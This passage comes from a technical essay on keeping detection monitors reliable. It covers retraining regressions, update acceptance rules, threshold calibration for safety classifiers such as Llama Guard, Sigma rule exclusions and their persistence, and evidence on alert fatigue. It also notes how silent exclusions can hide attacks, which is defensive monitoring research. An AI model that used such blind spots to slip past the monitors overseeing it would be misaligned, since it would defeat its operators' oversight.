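With the capped queue in the earlier example, the team would read on average only 14.4 of the 16 old catches.

Retraining can reduce recall even when the new material has little to do with the old. *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?* (2026) tested three methods for finding anomalies in images, training each on bottles and then on cables. After the cable training, AUROC for bottles (the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous item higher than a random normal one) fell from 99.5% to 93.9% with one method, from 100% to 98.4% with another and from 98.4% to 89.1% with the third. Two categories are a very small test, but an engineer who checked only the cables would have missed all three drops.

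### No lost case, or a bounded loss?

An engineer could promise that the new version will keep every stored catch. This rule is easy to explain and needs no severity scores. It suits a path joined by OR, where any loss means the software has a fault. It also suits cases so serious that no number of new catches would make up for missing one, such as a request that would give someone a working route to a chemical weapon.

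The rule is much harder to satisfy after retraining. In the Android study described earlier, one retrained detector newly missed 1.16% of malware. At that rate, if losses were independent, a new version would have about a 10% chance of keeping all 200 old catches. Engineers would have to reject nearly every update, including some that gain many more catches than they lose. They might also be tempted to remove failing cases from the set or train on them until they pass. A monitor whose verdicts vary from run to run can break the rule even without an update.

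The alternative is to limit the total loss, weighted by severity. For example, a lost minor case could count as one point, a moderate case as three and a severe case as ten, with a limit of 12 points. Ten minor losses would pass, but eight minor and two severe losses would total 28 points and fail. New catches must not reduce the total, or the operator would again see a net figure that hides losses.

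The weights are a matter of judgement, and engineers could adjust them to favour an update they like, so the operator should fix them beforehand. A total can also look acceptable when every loss came from one kind of attack. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues set a margin for each group of cases and require the update to pass in all of them. Because failing in one group is enough to reject the update, engineers don't need to make each test stricter as they add groups, but they do need enough cases in every group. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on small classifiers of handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test images per digit and a margin of three percentage points, it rejected every proposed update, including ones that were more accurate on average. Even with no losses, 36 cases can only show that the loss is below about 8%, which isn't enough to meet a three-point margin.

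Engineers can combine the two rules by allowing no losses among a few dozen severe cases, which they review by hand, and applying a weighted limit to the rest. For an addition that does not change the old paths, the stricter rule should apply to the whole set, because there will be no losses if the isolation works.

Both rules become much less reliable if engineers keep adjusting a version and testing it on the same cases. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 harmful candidates, each with at most a 5% chance of passing. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. It is simpler to tune on one set of cases and test the final choice once on another.

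### An update that raised recall and false alarms together

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a recent use of an acceptance rule. The system adds small probes to existing safety classifiers. Each probe estimates whether a classifier's verdict is wrong under the operator's written policy, and reverses the verdict if so. When a new kind of harmful content appears, the system first retrains the probes on newly labelled cases. If that doesn't restore performance, it fine-tunes the classifier.

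They fixed the rule in advance: recall could fall by at most five percentage points, and the share of harmless content blocked could rise by at most five. In one simulated wave of disinformation, updated probes repeatedly failed the rule, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, on 480 examples. They repeated the training with five random seeds and tested every version on the same 3,420 items, of which 678 were unsafe:

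| System | Recall | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.3% | 4.7% |
| Original classifier with probes | 78.6% | 3.2% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuned classifier with probes | 79.1% | 3.1% |

Fine-tuning raised the classifier's recall by 6.3 points but also made it block more harmless items. On a subset of 2,820 items, the raw version exceeded the limit on blocking with four of the five seeds. With retrained probes, the fine-tuned classifier stayed within the limit with all five, but lost about half of the gain in recall.

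The original classifier with probes also passed on the 2,820 items, so fine-tuning may have been unnecessary. It had failed the routine test earlier because that test used only 300 items. A comparable set of 300 contained 47 unsafe items, so missing one more lowered recall by 2.1 points, and one fine-tuned version failed the routine test by a single item. The larger test compared measured values with the limits, like the first rule in Zhang and colleagues' table. The original classifier with probes had a recall of 78.4%, above the required 76.05%, but its 95% interval ran from 74.8% to 81.5%, so it would have failed a strict non-inferiority test even with 573 unsafe examples.

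New errors and corrections can offset each other in real data, as they did on a separate set of 1,290 items. Depending on the seed, fine-tuning made four to eight correct verdicts wrong and three to eight wrong verdicts correct, but the net change was never more than four items.

This was only one episode, an AI judge supplied the labels, and the test set had a high proportion of harmful examples. The five-point limit on blocking would be far too loose for the example monitor, where it would allow about 50,000 extra false alarms a day.

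### Thresholds with a guaranteed limit

An engineer can also choose the threshold so that false alarms stay within the limit. Schirmer and colleagues do this for the simple monitor described at the start, which raises an alarm when a safety score falls below a threshold. They try different thresholds on labelled calibration cases and choose the highest one that keeps false alarms within the limit, so that the monitor catches as much harm as the limit allows.

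Their first method guarantees the limit on average. With *n* harmless calibration cases, the threshold must satisfy

(false alarms + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 allows for the next harmless case, which might be a false alarm. For a limit of 0.05%, the engineer needs at least 1,999 harmless cases with no false alarms. The limit holds only on average across possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set could still give a threshold that exceeds it. The second method keeps the chance of such a threshold below a chosen level, such as 5%. At 5%, it needs about 6,000 harmless cases with no false alarms, the same number as the 3/*n* rule.

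The engineer can apply this to an addition by calibrating the new path alone. If the path's own false-positive rate stays within 0.02%, joining it to the old monitor by OR raises the overall false-positive rate by at most 0.02 percentage points. Guaranteeing that limit on average takes at least 4,999 harmless cases.

Schirmer and colleagues tested both methods on AI solutions to mathematics problems and on harmful conversations, and false alarms stayed within the limits. Recall depended on the quality of the score. It was close to 100% on one set of harmful outputs, which resembled the scoring model's training data, but stayed below 80% on another set that did not. The same methods can limit missed detections instead, but this causes more false alarms. One of the experiments used false-alarm limits from 5% to 50%, at least 100 times the example monitor's rate of 0.05%, so it gives little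 direct evidence about limits that low.

The guarantees require the calibration cases and the live cases to be exchangeable, which means that they come from the same source and that nobody could tell them apart statistically if they were shuffled together. This assumption fails if an attacker changes tactics or a large new group of harmless users arrives.

### After release

Leong measured how badly a related guarantee can fail. The method gives each prompt a set of possible labels and aims to include the true label 90% of the time. It came close to that target on ordinary prompts for all four classifiers. On paraphrased harmful prompts, the sets included the true label only 18% to 40% of the time. This was a severe test, because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones were all labelled harmful. However, a coordinated attack could produce a similar change in part of a monitor's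 traffic.

Drift alarms check for such changes without labels. Sandoval and Topcu's version detected all ten kinds of new harmful content in every run, when the new content made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. It also raised an alarm on 14 of 90 streams with no change. In Leong's simulations, the most sensitive detectors detected new content at 4% of traffic, after more than 900 prompts. All harmful content together makes up 0.002% of the example monitor's traffic, so it would have to grow 2,000-fold to reach 4%. Drift alarms can warn an operator that the calibration is out of date, but they are unlikely to reveal a rare attack that the monitor misses.

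Engineers can check recall after release by sending known attacks through the live monitor at regular intervals and confirming that each produces an alert that someone reads. They can check false alarms by labelling a random sample of the new path's alerts. The path should add about 150 false alarms a day. If alerts were independent, that count would typically vary by about 12 either way, and a count above 190 would deserve investigation. Real alerts cluster, so the variation seen during shadow deployment is a better basis for that threshold.

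Repeated checks can falsely warn that a monitor has got worse. If a team runs a separate test with a 5% false-warning rate every day on an unchanged monitor, it has a 79% chance of at least one false warning in 30 days. Balachandran's method uses bounds that stay valid however often the team checks, as long as traffic is stable. With sudden bursts of unusual traffic, the bounds were wrong 15.9% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Restarting the calculation on recent traffic brought this down to 6.5%.

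Small losses also add up over successive updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that updated a safety classifier at the security company Sangfor over six rounds, taking 16 to 24 hours to adapt to each new threat. To limit false alarms when adding a category such as gambling, the agents trained the classifier on harmless requests about the same topic. The paper reports that the classifier kept its general ability to screen content. But an operator who updates this often can't rely only on comparing each version with the one before. If the example monitor's operator allowed 0.02 percentage points of extra false alarms in each of 12 updates, the rate could rise from 0.05% to 0.29% without any update failing that comparison.

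Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every version with a fixed reference or keeping a cumulative budget. The operator can also keep the reference version running in shadow deployment on a sample of live traffic. If both versions suddenly flag more harmless exchanges, the traffic has probably changed. If only the new one does, the engineers should look for the fault in their update.

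## Quieting a noisy detection and what it costs

A new path can stay within its limit during testing and exceed it a month later, perhaps because a customer has installed new software or a project has started to move large files. The operator can respond in five main ways:

| Response | What changes | What the monitor may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rule more precisely | The rule matches fewer harmless events | Variants of the attack that the new wording doesn't match |
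| Add an exclusion | The rule stays silent in a named circumstance | Any attack in that circumstance |
| Lower its priority | Alerts go to a less urgent queue | Nothing from the log, but analysts may read an alert late or never |
| Limit its repeats | Software groups similar alerts or caps their number | A separate attack that falls into the same group |
| Remove it | The rule stops running | Everything that no other path catches |

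Elastic's *Tune detection rules* recommends rewriting a rule if it would catch normal behaviour in any organisation, and adding an exclusion if a well-written rule fires on activity that one organisation knows to be safe.

In practice, an exclusion is often the easiest way to stop a known source of noise. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that rewriting a rule takes time and retesting, and is often impossible because nothing in the log distinguishes the harmless case from the harmful one. Lowering the rule's priority leaves just as many alerts, and removing the rule means losing everything it catches.

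Whether an exclusion is worth having depends on whether it silences real catches along with false alarms. The path in the running example adds 150 false alarms and two catches a day, or 75 false alarms per catch. If an exclusion silences 60 of the false alarms and keeps both catches, the ratio improves to 45. If it also silences one catch, the ratio worsens to 90, even though the queue is shorter. The operator will notice the drop in alarms on the first day, but nothing will draw attention to the missing catch.

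### An exclusion in a Sigma rule

Sigma is an open format for detection rules, which engineers can convert for use in many security products. The following simplified, invented rule looks for uploads of at least a gigabyte, which might be data theft:

```
title: Large upload to an outside host
logsource:
  category: proxy
detection:
  selection:
    bytes_sent|gte: 1000000000
  filter_backup:
    source_host:
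      - 'backup-01'
  condition: selection and not filter_backup
```

The first version had only the `selection` block, and it fired every night when the server backup-01 copied its files to an outside backup provider. An engineer then added the `filter_backup` block and the words `and not filter_backup`. The rule now ignores large uploads from backup-01.

A year later the company buys a second backup server, and another engineer adds the line `- 'backup-02'` to the list. Sigma treats the values in a list as alternatives, so the filter now applies to uploads from either server. The rule no longer reports any large upload from backup-02, but its blocks, fields and condition are unchanged, so a program that compares only the structure of the two versions will find no difference.

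Many customers can't see the rest of a rule when they add an exclusion to it. Kaspersky's *Exclusions in a Sigma rule* describes a product that hides the conditions of its supplied rules because it treats them as intellectual property, and lets customers add only exclusions.

Analysts can also easily write an exclusion that is broader than they intended. In its guide to false positives in Sentinel, its security monitoring software, Microsoft recommends combining attributes so that an exclusion applies only when, for example, a certain address and a certain user appear in the same alert. But the guide's example query keeps an event only if both the address and the user differ from the listed ones, so it discards every event that matches either one. Changing the query's "and" to "or" would produce the narrow exclusion Microsoft describes.

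### How public rules change

Companies rarely publish their detection rules, so researchers have studied public collections. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traced 6,859 rule histories from the Sigma project and the software company Splunk. Maintainers had changed the detection logic of about 56% of the rules at least once.

The researchers had GPT-5 compare the old and new text of each revision and label its purpose. In the Sigma collection, 41% of revisions widened coverage, 30% reduced false positives, and 12% did both. The purpose of the rest was unclear. The median gap between false-positive fixes was 32 days, compared with 125 days between revisions that widened coverage. Long and Evans suggest that maintainers fix false alarms as users encounter them and add coverage when new threats appear.

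They report that roughly a quarter to a third of rules alternate between wider coverage and fewer false positives. Among rules whose logic changed, 29.8% alternate in Sigma and 26.2% in Splunk, but as shares of all rules, the figures are about 17% and 14%. At least half of the alternating rules changed direction only once, which could just mean that someone wrote a broad rule and later tuned it. The labels are based on the text of the rules, since neither collection records how many alerts a rule raised in use.

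Long and Evans found that when maintainers reversed a structural change to a Sigma rule in the very next revision, they typically did so within five days. That figure can't show how long the other changes last. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran therefore used the same Sigma histories to follow each exclusion from the day a maintainer added it. Their program counts the exclusions in a rule, and the values inside them, before and after each of 8,234 revisions to detection logic:

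| What the revision did | Revisions |
|---|---|
| Added exclusions without widening the rule | 1,642 |
| Withdrew exclusions | 304 |
| Widened the rule and added a guard against new false alarms | 73 |
| Rewrote the rule with no net change in exclusions | 354 |
| Left the exclusions unchanged | 5,861 |

Maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they removed them. In 503 of the 1,642 cases (31%), they only added a value to an existing exclusion, like backup-02 in the invented rule. The additions were concentrated in 524 rules, about one in eight. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider.

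The median rule was 492 days old when it gained an exclusion, so better testing before release would have prevented only some of these exclusions.

The 73 revisions that both widened and guarded a rule are less than 1% of the total, whereas Long and Evans labelled 12% of Sigma revisions as doing both. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran count an exclusion even when it is a single new value in a list, but they count a widening only when the rule gains a whole new condition. If a maintainer adds one target to an existing list and one matching exclusion, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's program records only a narrowing. Long and Evans describe a rule that maintainers repeatedly changed this way, because each new target also needed an exclusion for its legitimate form. The count of 73 is therefore probably too low, and some of the 1,642 narrowings probably also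 widened the rule.

### How reliable the count is

To check the program, the first author labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' comments. Of the revisions the program had classed as narrowing, 58 were clear enough to judge, and the program was right about 48 of them, a precision of 0.828 (95% interval 0.711 to 0.904). At that precision, about 1,360 of the 1,642 additions are real. If all 304 withdrawals are real, the ratio of additions to withdrawals falls from 5.4 to about 4.5.

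The estimated recall of 0.911 is rough, because it depends on only 35 negative cases that the author could decide. Just 13 of them represent the 5,861 revisions that the program classed as leaving exclusions unchanged. The author found no missed narrowing among the 13, but that is too few cases to rule out a miss rate of up to about 21%. At that rate, the program would have missed some 1,200 more narrowings, and its recall would be near 50%. This is unlikely, because the program had found no change in the number of exclusions in those revisions.

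The study's only rater could not decide 27 of the 120 cases, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran say that a second rater would be the most valuable addition. They also describe changes that the program gets wrong. For example, when several specific exclusions are replaced with one broad one, it records a withdrawal. They conclude that the true imbalance is larger than they report. However, the difference in definitions described above biases the ratio in the opposite direction, so the ratio is better treated as an estimate than as a minimum.

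The maintainers' comments support the general finding. Words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appeared in 30.9% of comments on revisions that added exclusions, compared with 3.0% of comments on revisions that neither added nor removed exclusions.

### Why exclusions stay

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could measure the duration of 1,584 additions. They used a standard method for estimating survival that allows for exclusions too recent to have been observed for long:

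| Time since the exclusion was added | Still in force |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 89.9% |
| 3 years | 86.7% |

These figures also rely on totals. If a maintainer withdraws a different exclusion from the same rule, the program may record the wrong one as removed. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran mention this error and call 86.7% a lower bound. But if a maintainer replaces one exclusion with another in a single revision, the total doesn't fall and the program counts the old one as still in force, so the error can go in either direction. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also traced each exclusion in one rule and found that 24 of 27 remained and the other three had only been respelled.

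One of the broad exclusions in that rule has a comment that users should replace it with the exact programs they run. It had not changed for about three and a half years.

The study found no sign that maintainers review an exclusion sooner when it sits on the only rule for a particular attack technique. Of 71 exclusions on such rules, 63 were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 on rules with some overlap, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.49). Dhananjeyan and Kumaran conclude that whether an exclusion persists doesn't depend on whether its rule has a substitute, but a non-significant result with only eight removals in the smaller group is too weak to show that. A rough calculation that ignores differences in follow-up time puts the smaller group's removal rate between 0.4 and 1.6 times that of the other group. The technique labels also come from the people who wrote the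 rules, and nobody checks the labels systematically.

The researchers propose that exclusions persist because they remove the alerts that would have prompted a review. An analyst who gets a puzzling alert may check whether the rule is still right. After an exclusion is added, the rule still fires elsewhere and seems to work, but activity in the excluded circumstance produces no alerts. In the invented rule, nobody would be reminded that backup-01 is exempt, even if the company started using that server for something else.

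The timing of removals fits this explanation. About half happened within six months and three quarters within a year, as one would expect if people mostly reconsider an exclusion while they still remember it. But the pattern would be the same if the remaining exclusions were correct, because maintainers would fix the mistakes early and keep the rest while the backup software still runs every night. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to check whether the original cause of the false alarms still exists for a sample of old exclusions.

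Old exclusions matter more if an attacker can exploit them, and many depend on attributes that an attacker controls. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the values that refer to file locations, while 33% would require privileged access. Attackers can also read the exclusions because the rules are public. The researchers did not observe any attacks, so the study does not show that anyone has used these gaps.

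### Writing rules that need fewer exclusions

Since exclusions tend to stay, it matters whether engineers can design rules to be quieter. Teuwen and colleagues studied this at the commercial security operations centre described earlier, using about 30 million alerts, 290,000 rule revisions and 42 incidents. A small minority of rules caused most of the noise, while about 80% of the rules that fired raised less than one alert a day.

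The researchers inspected 54 noisy rules, drew up six design principles and refined them with two experts. They then took 182 rules and sorted them into six groups, each aimed at a similar threat. Within each group, they estimated how following a principle changed the number of unnecessary alerts. Some groups had too little variety to test every principle:

| Design principle | Groups tested | Effect on unnecessary alerts |
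|---|---|---|
| Match the harmful act itself rather than something associated with it | 1 | Fell from 0.51 to 0.10 per rule per day |
| Fire only if the attack succeeded | 3 | Fell in all three |
| Limit repeated alerts | 2 | Fell by 99% in one, no significant change in the other |
| Add exceptions for harmless causes | 2 | No significant change |
| Match a general feature that variants of the attack share | 6 | Rose in three, no significant change in three |
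| Match the feature wherever it appears | 4 | No significant change |

The 99% reduction comes from a group of only nine rules, all for one software vulnerability. The result for exceptions (also called exclusions) is weak evidence about whether they work, because only five rules in the two groups had any. Engineers also tend to add exceptions to rules that are already noisy, which could hide a real benefit.

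The last two principles are meant to preserve coverage, but matching a general feature often made rules noisier. For example, one rule flags web requests that carry the default name of a common programming library. The rule can detect several kinds of malware that use the library, but legitimate software uses it too, and a single harmless program can set off an alert with every request. A rule that matched a feature specific to one kind of malware would raise fewer false alarms but would miss the other kinds.

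In one group, the rules that matched a general feature were the same ones that relied on an indirect sign of the attack, so the researchers couldn't tell which of the two choices caused the noise. The trade-off is still plausible and fits Axelsson's observation about general attack signatures.

An analyst at the centre then rewrote some of the noisiest rules according to the principles. The researchers ran both versions on a public recording of known attacks. The new rules still detected every successful attack and raised far fewer alerts. For one type of attack, alerts fell from 320 to 3. In live use over 27 days, the new rules raised 167,245 fewer alerts than the old ones, a reduction of 98%.

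Whether recall stayed the same depends on whether detecting a failed attack counts as a catch. The old rules raised 46 alerts about a failed attempt to guess passwords, and the new ones raised none. The centre wanted this because it reports only successful attacks, but another operator might call it a regression. The 27-day live trial was also too short to show whether recall changed. At the earlier rate of 42 incidents in 390 days, about three would be expected during the trial, and the rewritten rules might not have been responsible for catching any of them.

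The results suggest that engineers should try rewriting a noisy rule before adding another exclusion, as long as the log contains something that distinguishes the harmful case from the harmless one.

### Sound engineering or lost recall?

Most exclusions respond to a real problem, and leaving the noise in place is often worse. If the upload rule stays noisy, its operator may eventually switch it off and lose its catches from every machine instead of from one backup server. Some exclusions also add little risk. About 18% of the file-location values in the Sigma study are both narrow and hard for an attacker to satisfy, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend leaving those alone. High persistence is not a problem when an exclusion is still correct.

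The argument against exclusions is that nobody counts the attacks they hide. An operator can report that an exclusion removed 60 alerts a day, and the monitor's measured precision will rise. But any attack the exclusion hides becomes a missed case, which operators mostly can't see. Public rule collections make this worse, because an exclusion written to solve one company's problem reaches every organisation that uses the rule. Organisations that never ran the software it was written for get the same gap in detection with no benefit.

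Exclusions still matter when a rule is old. At the centre that Teuwen and colleagues studied, 10 of the 42 incidents were detected only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years.

None of these studies replayed attacks through the same rules with and without their exclusions, so the amount of lost recall is unknown. The 1,642 additions could mean a serious loss or almost none, depending on how many attacks fall inside them. On this evidence, adding an exclusion is usually reasonable, but engineers should measure how much recall it loses, especially when they already have known attacks to replay.

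### What to record with each exclusion

An exclusion should have an owner, a reason, an expiry date and a positive test, which is a harmful case that the rule must still catch. For the backup server, the record might be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The engineer who runs the backups |
| Reason | The server sends a nightly copy to the outside backup provider |
| Expiry date | Six months from now, or when the provider changes |
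| Positive test | The server uploads two gigabytes to an unfamiliar host |

The invented rule fails this test because it excludes every large upload from backup-01, whatever the destination. The engineer can fix it by adding the provider's host name to the `filter_backup` block. Sigma requires all the fields in a block to match, so the rule would then exclude only uploads from backup-01 to the provider, and would fire on the upload to the unfamiliar host. The recorded reason already contained the missing condition, which is a good argument for writing the reason before the exclusion.

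Whenever engineers add or change an exclusion, they should rerun the rule's positive tests with all its exclusions in place, because the change can make a previously passing test fail. They should also replay the stored harmful cases and list any that the monitor no longer catches. Much of this can be automated. For example, the security company SCYTHE offers an open-source framework for testing that Sigma rules still fire.

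Some software already lets exceptions expire. In Sentinel, an analyst can create an exception that automatically closes matching incidents and records why. It expires after 24 hours unless the analyst chooses a longer period. Microsoft notes that the time limit reduces the chance of missing a real attack. Exceptions written into the rule itself are more permanent.

Expiry dates do little good if the owner renews every exclusion without checking whether it is still needed. When an exclusion is due for review, engineers can run the rule without it in shadow deployment and see whether the harmless alerts return. The trial has to be long enough to include the activity that used to trigger them.

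The operator can also keep a record of what an exclusion silences. Elastic suggests making a copy of the rule with a lower risk score. The original rule excludes the known-safe activity and the copy fires only on that activity, which keeps those alerts out of the urgent queue. This addresses the mechanism that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose, because the low-priority alerts can still prompt a review. If the backup server normally makes 30 large uploads a month and suddenly makes 45, its owner can find out why. Someone has to read the low-priority alerts occasionally, or at least count them.

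The Sigma study examined 5,336 file-location values, and reviewing all of them at ten minutes each would take about 890 hours. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend that a team with a large backlog start with the values that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy. Reviewing these 657 values would take about 110 hours. A program can pick them out from the text of the rules, but the owner has to check whether each exclusion is justified, because that depends on what the organisation runs.

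## Whether false alarms lead operators to switch monitors off

People who write detection rules often justify an exclusion, or a strict limit on false alarms, by predicting that an operator who gets too many will eventually switch the monitor off. This prediction has three premises: alerts take more hours than the operator has, false alarms make people respond less to true ones, and operators react by ignoring or disabling detections. The evidence for these premises varies a lot in quality, and some of it comes from companies that sell a remedy.

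### Four conditions that look alike

An analyst who closes an alert without reading it may have alert fatigue, a decline in attention and response among people who handle many alerts, most of them false or unimportant. Other conditions can produce the same behaviour but call for different remedies:

| Condition | What is wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | The alerts need more hours than the team has | More staff, or fewer alerts |
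| Alert fatigue | People pay less attention to each alert after handling many | Shorter stretches of alert work, or fewer alerts |
| Distrust | People have learned to expect a false alarm | More accurate rules, or evidence they can check |
| Burnout | Months of strain have exhausted people, and some leave | A change in the job itself |

A day with few alerts helps to show whether analysts are overloaded or distrust a rule. Overloaded analysts will use the day to catch up, while analysts who distrust the rule will dismiss its alerts as quickly as before.

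Researchers often blur these conditions. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, use "alert fatigue" for a team that can investigate only a limited number of its alerts, which is overload. Ndichu and colleagues offer a formal definition with three measures: the share of benign alerts that analysts wrongly call malicious, the share of alerts that get no decision, and the loss of accuracy during a shift. They write the last one as

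Δ*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*)

where *Q*(0) is an analyst's accuracy at the start of the shift and *Q*(*t*) is the accuracy after time *t*. Alert fatigue exists, on their definition, when any of the three exceeds what the site tolerates. But only the loss of accuracy measures a decline in the analyst. A well-rested team with too few people would leave many alerts undecided and so count as fatigued.

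Staff turnover is a poor measure of burnout from false alarms, because people leave for many reasons. Crowley's (2026) yearly survey of security operations centres for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that meaningful work was the main reason analysts stayed, for the third year in a row, and that pay ranked fourth.

### Whether alerts exceed the hours available

The new path adds 150 false alerts a day to the example monitor, which take 12.5 hours to handle at five minutes each. Whether a team can absorb them depends on how much spare time it has. The old monitor's 516 daily alerts take 43 hours, so six people working eight hours each have five hours to spare. With the new path, the monitor raises 668 alerts a day, which take almost 56 hours, and the same six people fall nearly eight hours further behind every day.

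These figures depend heavily on handling time, and published estimates of it vary widely. In CRITICALSTART's *The Impact of Security Alert Overload* (2019), a survey of just over 50 professionals by a company that sells outsourced monitoring, 78% said an average alert took them at least ten minutes. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* reports an average of 75 minutes, from a 2026 survey of 250 people for Prophet Security, which sells AI software that investigates alerts. In Layman and Roden's *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), volunteers had all the relevant facts on one screen, and those who saw mostly false alarms took 21 seconds per alarm.

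| Time per alert | Hours a day for 150 false alerts |
|---|---|
| 21 seconds | 0.9 |
| 5 minutes | 12.5 |
| 10 minutes | 25 |
| 75 minutes | 188 |

The 75-minute figure can hardly apply to every alert. A centre that investigated 72% of its 500 daily alerts at that pace would need 56 people working on nothing else. The figure probably covers only full investigations, not the quick look that most alerts get.

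Survey respondents report that many alerts go uninvestigated, but the share varies by survey. Prophet Security's respondents put it at 28% in 2026, and its 2025 survey found 40%, according to e-ChannelNews. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a higher share, from a survey commissioned by another vendor, Crogl. Techzine reports 63%, from a survey of 1,450 people by the vendor Vectra AI. All three vendors sell security products and benefit if customers believe the backlog is large.

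The SANS Institute's surveys also suggest that teams are short of time. Its 2025 survey found that two-thirds of teams cannot keep pace with their alerts, according to Fuchs's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which SANS published. SANS (2025) also described budgets as insufficient, with very few organisations reporting surplus resources. But staff shortages may not be the worst problem. In the 2026 survey, they ranked below poor visibility across the organisation, which 24% of 69 security leaders named as their biggest barrier, according to MEA Tech Watch's *24% of cyber leaders cite lack of enterprise-wide visibility* (2026).

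Interviews suggest a less serious problem. *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 people from nine organisations who write or change the rules for network monitors. They generally said they had enough resources. One described a team that could process about 300 alerts a day and received almost exactly that many, of which its first-line analysts passed on about five. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues, which *Alert Alchemy* discusses, concluded that false positives did not have a major effect on operations centres.

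Vermeer and colleagues suggest that their interviewees reported no budget problems because centres match the work to their capacity, partly by limiting noisy rules. If a team's queue is manageable because the team has already removed the detections it couldn't handle, that queue is weak evidence against the argument that noise leads teams to remove detections.

Fewer alerts don't necessarily save time. Techzine reports that respondents' daily alerts fell from 3,832 in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025, but the hours they spent sorting them did not fall. This may be because software removed the alerts that people used to dismiss in seconds.

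### Whether false alarms weaken the response to true ones

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to respond less, or more slowly, to a true alarm after many false ones. Layman and Roden tested for it with 52 volunteers at a university in North Carolina, who played junior security analysts for up to an hour. Each alarm reported "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two distant cities within a few hours. The volunteers decided whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst. They could see details such as failed logins and consult a playbook of typical travel times.

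One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false. No volunteer knew how reliable the detector was or received feedback on their answers. The researchers excluded one volunteer who failed an attention check.

| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 25 | 26 |
| True alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| True alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
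| Escalations that were correct, mean | 80% | 42% |
| All decisions that were correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in true alarms escalated was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.098), and the differences in mean and median had opposite signs. A rough 95% interval for the difference in means runs from a loss of about 21 percentage points to a gain of about three, so the study was too small to rule out a serious loss and doesn't show that false alarms are harmless.

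The volunteers' judgement hardly differed between the two groups. The share of correct escalations fell mainly because the second group saw many more false alarms. The averages imply that the first group escalated about 20% of its false alarms. If the second group had escalated the same shares of true and false alarms as the first, about 39% of its escalations would have been correct, close to the actual 42%. The base-rate effect therefore also affects the senior analysts who receive the escalations.

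The clearest effect is on speed, since the group with more false alarms took 40% longer to judge the same number of alerts. A noisy new rule could therefore slow work on old alerts too, although probably not by much in the running example, where the share of false alerts rises only from 96.9% to 97.3%.

The volunteers couldn't skip an alarm or switch off the detector, and nobody had worked with it for months, so the experiment tests whether people can still recognise a true alarm but not whether they will keep checking alarms. William Roden's related thesis even suggests that analysts become comfortable with high false alarm rates, because false alarms teach them what normal activity looks like. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019) bases this claim partly on Roden's personal experience, so the claim is better treated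 as a hypothesis.

Other experiments did find a loss. Layman and Roden describe a 2018 study by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless. The example monitor's alerts are 97% false, which is between the rates in the two experiments, so neither result applies to it directly. In a 2012 study by Dutt and colleagues, one group trained on alarms that were 52% true and another on alarms that were 12% true. Both then judged a set that was 32% true. The group that had seen more real attacks in training caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. This suggests that some of the harm from false alarms comes from too little practice with real attacks, which fewer hours or longer breaks wouldn't fix.

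Evidence for distrust is stronger. Layman and Roden summarise experiments by Bliss, Gérard, Manzey and others in which researchers told people that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and people complied with it at roughly the rate they were told. If analysts treated the example monitor the same way, they would act on only 2.7% of its alerts, and if they chose those at random, they would reach one true alert about every two days. This estimate extrapolates far below the tested range, and analysts don't choose at random, but it gives an idea of how damaging distrust could be.

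In some of these experiments, participants tended to obey every alarm or ignore every alarm unless they could check them, in which case they checked more often and responded more slowly. Layman and Roden's volunteers had a playbook to check against, which may explain why they still caught most of the true alarms. An engineer who can't make a new path more accurate could therefore at least attach the evidence an analyst needs to judge its alerts.

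Controlled experiments like these are very different from work in an operations centre. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small part of the 87 main studies in their survey had field evidence, and these are mostly about software for sorting alerts. They also report that analysts faced with a stream of poor alerts suppress whole groups of them, skim by severity and rely too much on the tool's severity score. But their main source for this is an interview study by Alahmadi and colleagues, which did not measure how many attacks the analysts missed.

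### What operators switch off

Vermeer and colleagues give the most direct evidence of what operators remove. When asked what makes a good rule, all 17 interviewees mentioned the number of alerts it triggers, and 16 mentioned false positives. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern. This may be because news of a missed attack rarely reaches the person who wrote the rule, while a noisy rule causes trouble the same day.

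The interviewees described four kinds of removal:

| What the operator did | Reason | What the operator gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled single rules | They flooded analysts with alerts | Whatever those rules would have caught |
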